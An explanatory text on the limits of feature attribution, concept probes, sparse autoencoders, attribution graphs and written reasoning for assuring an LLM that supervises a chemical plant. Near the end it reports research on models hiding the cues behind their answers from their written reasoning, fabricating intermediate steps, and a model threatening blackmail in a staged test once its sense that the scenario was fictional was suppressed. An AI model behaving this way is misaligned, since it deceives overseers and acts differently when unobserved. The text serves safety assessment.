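The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in the 1950s to divide a group's gains from cooperation among its members. To apply it to a controller, an analyst switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline to their actual values and records how much the output changes each time. An input's effect can depend on the order of switching, so its score is the average change in output it produces over all possible orders.

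Consider a low selector, a common device that passes on the lower of two demands for valve opening. Both demands are 0 at the baseline and are now 1 and 3 points, so the output has risen from 0 to 1. Switching the first demand to its current value leaves the output at 0, because the second is still 0. Switching the second then raises the output to 1, so the second demand gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the first demand gets it all. Averaging the two orders gives each demand half a point.

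With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is a group of inputs other than i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The sum runs over every such group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i.

Lundberg and Lee based the popular SHAP method on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP usually averages over many background records instead of using one baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine three properties: the scores add up to the change in output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

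Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline r to the actual input x. It adds up each input's effect along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at r + α(x − r) and α running from 0 to 1

These scores also add up to the change in output, but for the low selector they differ from the Shapley values. The two demands rise together in the ratio of 1 to 3, so the first is always lower. It gets credit for the whole one-point change, and the second gets none. Sundararajan and colleagues, who used this function as an example, called the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective", so even a device this simple has no single answer to which input mattered most.

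### Why the scores recover a linear controller

A linear controller multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Switching input i from rᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whatever values the other inputs have. Every order gives the same change, so the Shapley average is that change too. For integrated gradients, the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ equals wᵢ everywhere, so the integral is simply wᵢ. Both methods therefore give

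score of input i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

which is the input's weight times its distance from the baseline.

The temperature controller from the previous section is linear. It moves the steam valve by 2 points per degree of error and by 0.2 points per degree-minute of accumulated error. Suppose the error is 3 degrees, the accumulated error is 20 degree-minutes, and the baseline is zero for both. The attribution scores are then 6 points for the error and 4 points for the accumulated error. Dividing each score by its input's distance from the baseline, 3 and 20, recovers 2 and 0.2. An assessor who has only this explanation and the baseline output can therefore reconstruct the controller and calculate its stability margins.

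This works only if every input differs from its baseline and the assessor already knows that the controller is linear. The scores cannot show that it is linear, because the scores add up for any controller.

The ranking of the inputs is less dependable than the weights, even here. With a zero baseline, the current error ranks first. If the analyst instead uses the moment when the disturbance began as the baseline, with an error of 2 degrees and no accumulated error, the scores become 2 for the current error and 4 for the accumulated error, so the accumulated error ranks first, although the controller and the situation are the same. The dossier reports that valve position ranked first but doesn't give the baseline, which can decide the ranking.

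### Two controllers with the same scores

A nonlinear controller can behave one way on every input anyone has checked and differently on others. For example, two controllers might set a steam valve using the temperature error x₁, in degrees, and the deviation of the feed flow from normal x₂, in per cent. Each input ranges from −10 to 10. Controller A moves the valve by 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ points. Controller B does the same, except when x₁ is between 6 and 6.5 and x₂ is between −8.5 and −8. In that region, it opens the valve fully and sends maximum steam to the reactor, even though the feed flow, which absorbs the heat, is about 8% below normal.

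If the baseline is zero for both inputs, calculating Shapley values at a test point (t₁, t₂) requires the output at four points: (0, 0), (t₁, 0), (0, t₂) and the test point itself. The dangerous region contains no point where either input is zero. A and B therefore have identical Shapley values at every test point outside the region.

Integrated gradients uses the outputs along the straight line from (0, 0) to the test point. That line crosses the region only if the test point is inside the region or directly behind it as seen from (0, 0). If the developer has no tests in either place, A and B also have identical integrated gradients at every tested point, so they pass the same tests with the same explanations even though only one is safe.

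The region takes up 1/1,600 of the input range, so 300 tests at random points would all miss it about 83% of the time. A region that depended on five inputs, each within a fortieth of its range, would take up about one part in 100 million. With more background records, SHAP evaluates the controller at more points, but gaps remain between them. The output of a typical neural network cannot jump as B's does, but it can rise steeply at the edge of such a region, so the same argument applies.

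A linear controller cannot have a hidden region like this, because a few weights determine its output for every input. This is why the scores were so informative about the temperature loop. For a neural network, attributions for tested cases give very little information about untested ones. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines a local explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model near one input. By that definition, a local explanation cannot support conclusions about distant inputs.

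### The impossibility theorems

The scores would still be useful if they reliably described the controller close to the tested points. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that Shapley values and integrated gradients require further assumptions to do even this.

For example, two controllers might each have opened a reactor's cooling valve by 10 points when the reactor is 10 degrees above its baseline temperature. Temperature is the only input, so both methods give it a score of 10 in both controllers. The first controller opens the valve by one point per degree. The second opens it by 1.5 points per degree up to 8 degrees, then closes it by one point for each further degree. If the reactor warms by another degree, the first controller will add cooling and the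 second will reduce it, even though their scores are the same.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is also linear in a special sense: if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
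- The input can vary continuously in an interval around its actual value, and the baseline includes some possible values outside that interval.
- The class of models is rich enough. For any local behaviour in question, it must contain all the continuous models that behave that way inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this if the local behaviour is itself made of linear pieces.

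Suppose an assessor uses only the scores to decide between two local behaviours, such as "opens further" and "starts to close". Under these conditions, no decision rule can guarantee a detection rate higher than its worst-case false alarm rate, so none can guarantee better results than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues add that a similar proof works for discrete inputs with enough possible values, which matters here because text is discrete.

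This is a worst-case result over a class of models, so it doesn't prove that the scores of a particular trained network are wrong. Training might favour well-behaved networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. In one family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the actual slope 25% to 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular and three made up of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input around its actual value and recorded whether the output rose and how much it changed. They compared these results with the conclusions a user would draw from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on the local slope sometimes did much better on tables, but no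 method beat guessing on images. These networks were small and none controlled a plant, but scores that fail on a table of wine measurements probably shouldn't be trusted for an LLM without separate evidence.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and querying the model many times. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries detect, without false alarms, over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. This guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Nobody has such a limit for an LLM supervisor, but the approach still works for a narrow question about one reading.

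### Experiments on the methods themselves

Researchers had practical reasons to doubt attribution before these theorems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. An explanation that stays the same after either change cannot describe what the network learned.

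Plain gradients passed the test, which checked whether the pictures changed when the model's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the signs of the scores were unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so a person could easily have mistaken the picture for a valid explanation.

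Later work made the verdicts less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the ranking of integrated-gradient scores lost nearly all correlation with the original once the last layer was randomised, which counts in the method's favour. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified test. Randomisation tests take little compute and remain useful for rejecting a method for a given task, but a method that passes may still give wrong scores.

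A developer can also deliberately deceive attribution methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a classifier that decides by race or gender alone while two popular attribution methods give it harmless-looking explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but reassuring scores are still weak evidence when the developer needs approval, even if the assessor calculates them independently.

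Attribution methods can disagree with each other, which is a problem even for honest developers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they frequently disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more. This makes the explanations more consistent, but they could still all be wrong.

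Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these failures to five choices built into each method: the quantity being explained, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the way the method alters inputs, and the rule by which scores add up. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. The dossier reports none of the five, so another engineer could not reproduce its finding.

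### Sensors that move together

Plant readings are rarely independent. Opening a steam valve changes the flow, pressure and temperature downstream, and critical measurements often have duplicate instruments.

Suppose a reactor has two thermometers, both showing 5 degrees above normal. The controller uses only the first and opens a cooling valve by 2 points per degree, or 10 points. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, the first thermometer scores 10 and the second scores 0. But Lundberg and Lee's formal definition uses the expected output given the known inputs, and each thermometer's reading predicts the other's. Under that definition, each scores 5, so the second thermometer gets half the credit even though the controller never uses it.

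Treating the inputs as independent gives the right answer here, but it requires running the model on readings in which one thermometer reads 5 degrees above normal and the other shows no change. That happens only when a thermometer has failed, so an LLM might diagnose a broken thermometer and recommend something quite different. The score would then partly measure how the model responds to instrument faults, which is not what the analyst wanted to know.

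*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values can treat redundant inputs inconsistently when one is derived from another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, studies rankings of inputs by their importance across a whole dataset. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can reverse the order of two strongly correlated inputs, and this kind of instability appeared in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings don't explain single decisions, so the paper bears only indirectly on the dossier. As a remedy, it proposes averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which would be prohibitively expensive for an LLM.

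### Scores for a language model

An LLM supervisor returns text, so the analyst first has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability of the next token, the probability of the whole command, or the setpoint in the command. Different choices can produce different attribution scores.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for long prompts. They require about a million combinations for 20 inputs and about 10⁹⁰³ for a prompt of 3,000 tokens. Analysts therefore sample a small fraction of the combinations or group the tokens, for instance by treating each sensor's line in the prompt as one input. Integrated gradients needs far fewer evaluations, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

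Many models also write a long passage of reasoning before they act. If that passage includes "the valve is probably sticking", an attribution of the final command may give most of the credit to those words and little to any sensor reading. The analyst then knows that the command followed from the diagnosis, but not where the diagnosis came from. To trace the diagnosis to the readings, the analyst has to change a reading and have the model write its reasoning again.

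Because the model draws its tokens at random, comparing one run with a reading and one without it shows almost nothing about the reading's effect. If the supervisor cuts the feed in 60% of runs with the true reading and 50% with an altered one, 200 runs of each give a standard error of about 5 percentage points for the difference, so a real 10-point effect is barely distinguishable from chance. Testing 40 readings this way, one at a time, takes 8,200 runs, or about three days on one machine at the 33 seconds per run that Vyas and colleagues measured for their newer model. This is practical for one failure but hardly for every decision.

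*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) tests a way to apply attribution to whole responses. Despite its name, the method, ConceptX, scores words in the prompt, not concepts in the model's internal activity. It selects words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, then removes different combinations of them or replaces them with neutral words or opposites. After each change, it compares the meaning of the new response with a target, usually the original response. A word scores highly if its presence brings the response closer to the target.

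The results are encouraging for short prompts. Amara and colleagues tested three models on prompts of fewer than 60 tokens. They measured faithfulness, or how well an explanation describes what produced the output, by keeping only the highest-scoring words and checking how closely the model's response matched the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token. They also wrote 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and tended to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases, while TokenSHAP did so in less than a tenth.

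Other comparisons were less favourable. Deleting the top-scoring word from prompts designed to elicit harmful answers cut the attacks' success rate from 46% to 24%. Deleting a random word cut it only to 38%, so the scores were informative. But simply asking GPT-4o mini which word to delete worked slightly better, cutting the rate to 23%.

A control room would be a harder test for ConceptX. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that it can overlook function words that express negation, so it could miss the "not" in "valve not open". Its similarity measure may also be too coarse, because "open the valve to 20%" and "open the valve to 80%" are similar sentences with very different effects on a reactor. The experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and limited responses to 100 tokens, so they don't show how well the method handles long prompts, extended reasoning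 or random sampling.

### What attribution is good for

Attribution is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. Suppose an installer has swapped two labels, so that the supervisor receives the cooling-water temperature labeled as the reactor temperature. The commands may look reasonable for weeks because the two temperatures usually rise and fall together. If a decision to cool the reactor then shows a high score for "cooling-water temperature" and almost none for "reactor temperature", an engineer has a reason to check the wiring. That check will show whether the labels are swapped, so the attribution only has to be right often enough to be worth following up.

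The same goes for a model that relies on a wrong cue, such as the time of day or the order of the alarms in the prompt. The ConceptX experiment with gender words shows that attribution can pick out a known cue of this kind more often than not, at least in short prompts. Sundararajan and colleagues presented debugging as a main use of their method, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification. A suspicious score can lead to a test that nobody would otherwise have run. But the theorems and the two steam-valve controllers show why an assessor should not take sensible-looking scores as evidence of safety.

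### Testing the valve-position finding

A change in feed composition caused the dossier's failed run. Attribution could not have identified this cause because composition was not among the supervisor's inputs. The method divides the whole change in output among those inputs, so a missing measurement gets no score, however much it mattered. The developer compared the supervisor's diagnosis with the fault programmed into the simulator and concluded from this that the supervisor lacked information. The attribution score adds only the hypothesis that the valve-position reading led the supervisor to diagnose a sticking valve.

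A replay experiment can test whether the valve-position reading mattered as much as the attribution suggests. The developer first reruns the failed scenario unchanged, say 50 times, to see how often the supervisor repeats the mistake. The developer then changes only that reading, so that the valve appears to follow its commands, and lets the supervisor reason from the beginning in another 50 runs. If the mistake falls from 40 runs to 5, the reading made a large difference. If it stays near 40, either the attribution was misleading or other readings were enough to cause the mistake.

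Two control experiments make the result easier to interpret. Changing an unrelated reading by a similar amount shows whether any disturbance to the prompt has the same effect. Changing the valve position together with the flow readings that depend on it shows whether the supervisor was reacting to the valve position or to a contradiction between the instruments. The developer should also insert the suspicious valve reading into upsets that the supervisor handled correctly. If the wrong diagnosis appears there too, the problem extends beyond one scenario, and the developer can build a new set of tests around it.

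Even a clear result would explain only one mistake. It wouldn't show that adding a composition trend stops the supervisor from relying too heavily on valve position, or how often the supervisor fails in situations nobody has simulated. An attribution confirmed by the replay would still not support the claim that the supervisor mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations.

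## What concept attribution and the model's written reasoning show

In the dossier's second explanation, concept attribution for the failed run gave its highest score to "sticking valve", a diagnosis that no instrument measures. The developer found this concept in the model's activations, the numbers an LLM computes between receiving its prompt and producing each token. Many models also write out their reasoning, which gives another account of the same decision in plain English. An assessor may be tempted to give concepts and written reasoning more weight than a list of scored inputs because they sound more like reasons.

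A developer who says that the concept "sticking valve" explains the command could mean three different things:

- The concept is readable. An engineer with access to the activations can tell from them that the prompt contained signs of a sticking valve.
- The concept has influence. If the engineer changes that part of the activations and nothing else, the command changes.
- The concept is the only influence. Nothing else in the model drives the command, in this upset or in the others that the safety claim covers.

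A safety claim based on a concept, such as the supervisor's diagnosis of a fault, requires that nothing else influence the supervisor's commands. If the diagnosis alone determined the commands, the developer could test the diagnoses and would not need to test the commands separately. But if the order of the alarms can also affect a command, the supervisor may diagnose a fault correctly and still do the wrong thing. Researchers can often show that a concept can be read from a model, and sometimes that it influences the output, but no current method shows that an LLM's command has no other influences.

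### Probes and concept activation vectors

The simplest way to look for a concept is a linear probe. Suppose the developer writes 200 descriptions of upsets, half of them with a sticking valve, and records 4,000 activations for each, just before the model writes its diagnosis. The probe is a weighted sum of those activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₀₀h₄₀₀₀ + b

The developer chooses the weights so that the score is positive for sticking valves and negative for everything else. With 4,000 weights and only 200 examples, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with shuffled labels. The probe therefore has to work on descriptions that weren't used to choose the weights.

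A probe that passes this test shows that the concept can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it, because activations also carry much information about the prompt that never affects the answer.

Concept activation vectors go a step further. Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced them in 2018 with a method called TCAV, which they used on image classifiers, for example to ask how much "stripes" mattered to the label "zebra". The analyst first trains a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from random examples. Its weights define a direction v in the space of activations. The analyst then calculates how the output y would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

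sensitivity = ∇y · v

The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which a small step towards a concept raises the probability of a given output. If a step towards "sticking valve" raises the probability of the command "stroke the valve" in 90 upsets out of 100, the score is 0.9. The analyst repeats the calculation with random examples in place of the concept, to check that a meaningless direction scores differently. The score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that barely changes the output can still score 0.9.

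### How a successful edit can mislead

The obvious way to test for influence is to edit the activations and see whether the command changes. This is much better than using a probe, but it can also give the wrong answer, as a toy model with three activations shows.

The first activation, a, is 1 when the readings suggest a sticking valve and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second, u, depends on the order of the alarms. The third, d, is 0 in every ordinary situation, although later layers would respond if it ever changed. The model's preference for stroking the valve is

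y = u + d

The model ignores the valve readings. A probe that uses only a detects "sticking valve" perfectly. So does a probe that adds a and d, because d is always 0 in the data and its weight makes no difference. Suppose the developer happens to get the second probe and uses its direction for an edit. One run has no signs of a sticking valve, and all three activations are 0. The developer copies the amount of "sticking valve" from another run, where a is 1, into this one along the probe's direction. The activations become a = 0.5, u = 0 and d = 0.5, so y rises from 0 to 0.5.

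The edit changed the model's preference through d, which is never active in normal use, so the developer is wrong to conclude from this that the concept drives the command. Makelov and others described this problem in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show why a successful edit does not identify the mechanism that the model normally relies on. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a mechanism that the model does use. If the model uses two routes to the same command, blocking either one may change nothing.

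### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV can find only the concepts someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular around 2023, produce a list of concepts without being told what to find. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many unrelated ones. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the activations h from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

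h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error

Each z is the strength of one dictionary entry, which researchers call a feature, and most are zero for any given token. Training penalises the size of the error and the number or total strength of the active features. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label such as "sticking valve".

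The concept's attribution score is then its strength times the effect of one unit on the output, zⱼ × (∇y · dⱼ). If "sticking valve" has a strength of 4 and each unit raises y by 0.5, the score is 2. The previous section applied the same rule to the inputs of a linear controller, but an LLM is only approximately linear, and only over small changes. The error term has no label, so its contribution to the command can't be attributed to a named concept.

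A small error does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four leading types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for plant safety because the concepts that matter most may be rare faults, such as sticking control valves, and a dictionary trained on ordinary web text has very few examples of these to learn from.

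Korznikov and colleagues also made dictionaries for real language models while keeping some of the dictionaries' parts at or near random values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained dictionaries: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted a feature's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. In the least restricted version, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, so some learning took place. The result therefore counts more against the tests than against the dictionaries, and a developer who reports a good score on one of these tests has not yet shown that the dictionary describes the model.

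Simple methods can also do better than autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark that tested whether edits could make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two edits used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. "Sticking valve" is a known target, so the dossier's developer should report how a plain probe performs on it. An autoencoder's dictionary of features is more useful for finding a cue that nobody suspected.

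The technique is improving. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes an autoencoder that compares activations with its dictionary by direction instead of size. On eight tests of whether a single feature matches a human concept, the average score rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, with no loss in reconstruction. That makes features easier to read, but the partly random dictionaries nearly matched fully trained ones on this type of test. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both probes and sparse autoencoders fail when familiar concepts appear in unfamiliar combinations, so new combinations of faults may be harder still for these methods.

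### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph tries to show how concepts lead to one another and finally to the output. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current version in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a replacement for the model's ordinary neuron layers. It computes the same outputs as nearly as it can, but with sparse features that people can label. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest replacement had 30 million features.
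2. Run one prompt through the model. Add an error term wherever the replacement differs, so that its output for this prompt matches exactly, and hold the attention pattern fixed.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the output. These contributions are the links of the graph.
4. Remove the weakest features and links. This typically cuts the number of features tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
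5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the story by changing them in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer. The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the concept of Texas was not the only influence, even for this simple question. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied.

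They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Measurements by Ameisen and colleagues help explain why the share is so low. Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half the cases, on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they disturbed a feature in both the original and the error-corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer.

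Three of the gaps they report would matter in a control room. The first is that the model's handling of unusual inputs can be hard to trace. When a request to write malware was given in scrambled spelling, almost everything in the graph over the scrambled words was unlabelled error, so nobody could trace why the model refused. An abnormal plant situation, described in tag numbers and alarm codes, may also be very different from the text the replacement model learned from.

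Attention causes another gap. The model correctly answered "B" when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from a list. The graph traced this answer to a feature marking B as the correct option, but did not show how the model identified B as correct. A supervisor that picks a diagnosis from a list of possible faults does a similar task.

The graphs also leave out inactive features unless the analyst adds them by hand, even though a model can give an answer because a concept was inactive. In the dossier, the supervisor may have blamed the valve because its "feed composition has changed" feature stayed inactive. A graph of the failed run could show a convincing path from the valve reading to "sticking valve" but omit that inactive feature, the more important part of the explanation.

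Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model's network can reproduce its most probable next tokens, which is some evidence that parts of a model's computation are compact enough to describe. But the dossier's claim is about mistakes rarer than 1 in 1,000, and some of those may begin with an improbable token, which this finding doesn't cover.

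### The strongest result so far, and what it leaves out

The best recent evidence for influence comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes how they measured the effect of a small change in each layer's activations on the final layer. They averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts, which is meant to remove effects peculiar to one prompt.

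Edits to these patterns had precise effects. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model activated the pattern for "spider" without writing the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. An edit through an unused route, like the one in the toy model, would be unlikely to produce the right answer to all four questions. Deleting the strongest patterns almost eliminated multi-step reasoning, but the model still wrote fluently.

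The same experiments also show other influences on the model's output. The researchers gave the model a Spanish text and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the text was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the text, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model had used the language of the text for every task, but only some of the tasks depended on the pattern the researchers had found. A model supervising a plant might likewise use one internal process to name a fault and another to choose a familiar command.

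The patterns also make up less than a tenth of the model's activity, yet removing them nearly abolished multi-step reasoning. A reconstruction with an error of 21.7% could therefore easily miss something important, and a developer cannot dismiss the unexplained part of a model just because it is small.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its method as approximate and incomplete. The basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might find "valve" and "stuck" but not "sticking valve". The paper also describes extensions to phrases. Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models, but it has released the code and a demonstration on open models, so outsiders can check the method.

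In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the model behaved well, and its patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active. When researchers switched those patterns off, it threatened blackmail in some runs. An assessor should ask whether a supervisor's good behaviour in a simulator also depends on signs that the plant is simulated.

If an assessor uses these methods and finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence of safety. Lindsey and colleagues say that in a safety case it would support only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they might well have missed the problem. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a supervisor contains a dangerous mechanism, and the method would detect such a mechanism a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If it detects nothing, the probability falls to about 7.7%.

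### A language model for nuclear reactor questions

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025), a study from Hanyang University in South Korea, applies this kind of analysis to a safety-critical industry and draws a conclusion about regulation. Lee started with Gemma-3-1b-it, a general language model with about a billion parameters. He used GPT-4o to generate 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents about boiling water reactors, trained the model on 80% of them, and kept the other 20%, about 260, for evaluation.

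Lee then compared the model before and after this training. From its last ordinary neuron layer, he picked the six neurons whose average activity had changed most and set their output to zero. He measured the effect with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Version of the model | Mean BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Before training on reactor documents | 0.027 |
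| After training | 0.150 |
| After training, six neurons silenced | 0.139 |

The drop from 0.150 to 0.139 was statistically significant, so the six neurons probably have some influence on the wording. But training had raised the score by 0.123, and silencing the neurons removed only 0.011 of that gain, or about 9%, so most of what the model learned about reactors is outside these six neurons.

Lee also reports no control in which six random neurons in the same layer are silenced, so the drop may have little to do with the chosen neurons' supposed expertise. He also chose the neurons using the same questions on which he measured the effect. This is a smaller problem, because he chose them by their activity and not by their effect on the score, but a fresh set of questions would have removed it.

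Lee also assigns roles to individual neurons. He calls one the "procedural logic" neuron because silencing it produced a nonsensical answer about when to switch from one set of emergency procedures to another. A single bad answer is weak evidence for such a role. In his examples of silencing all six neurons, detailed answers shrink to a sentence or two. These examples are probably not typical, because he also reports that silencing hardly changed the average length of answers.

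The paper's evidence doesn't support its conclusion that the method offers a pathway to "nuclear-grade" assurance and could help to qualify AI systems under nuclear rules, which require engineers to trace and verify a system's logic. BLEU doesn't check whether an answer is true, as Lee acknowledges, and the model answered questions without controlling anything. Most importantly, an inspector who verified the six neurons would have checked only a small part of what produces the answers. The paper also suggests recording normal activity and flagging departures from it, which is more promising because an alarm can be useful without a full explanation. The developer would still have to show how often the alarm catches wrong answers and how often it sounds for right ones.

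### The model's written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it acts, engineers can read its explanation without using these methods. The dossier's supervisor might have written, "The valve position changed but the flow did not respond, so the valve is probably sticking." An engineer can read that in seconds and disagree with it. However, the model produces its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the text to include what actually determined the command.

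To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it the same question with and without a hint at some answer. They then count how often the model mentions the hint in its reasoning when the hint changed its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

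Attribution graphs can show how this happens. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model with a target answer worked backwards from it and made up an intermediate value that would lead there, although its written steps looked like a calculation. Anthropic's 2026 experiments show that models can also carry out steps without writing them. When asked, a model worked out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its activations, but neither number appeared in the text.

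Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the good counterargument in 2025 that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text. In their experiments, models needed considerable help to hide what they were doing in such tasks. Diagnosing a fault from dozens of readings may be hard enough for this to apply, but handling a familiar alarm with a familiar response may not be. Atakishiyev and colleagues say it is unclear whether written reasoning is faithful in general, and the 2026 results give no reason to assume that it is.

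Like feature attribution, written reasoning is more useful to an assessor when it reveals a problem than when it looks sound. If the supervisor writes that it will ignore a pressure reading, the developer can investigate why. If its reasoning seems sensible but never mentions the pressure, the reading may or may not have affected its decision.

The developer can run the cue experiment on the supervisor itself, for example by adding a line to the shift log stating that the valve stuck last month. Suppose the developer adds this line to 200 upsets in which the valve is healthy, and the diagnosis changes to "sticking valve" in 40. If the reasoning mentions the log in only 10 of those 40, someone relying on the text would miss the cause of the other 30. The developer should also repeat the upsets without the added line to see how many diagnoses change by chance.

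A second experiment tests whether the text influences the command. The developer stops the supervisor after its diagnosis, replaces "sticking valve" with "change in feed composition", and lets it continue. If the command stays the same, the diagnosis did not produce it, at least in that run.

### Testing the "sticking valve" finding

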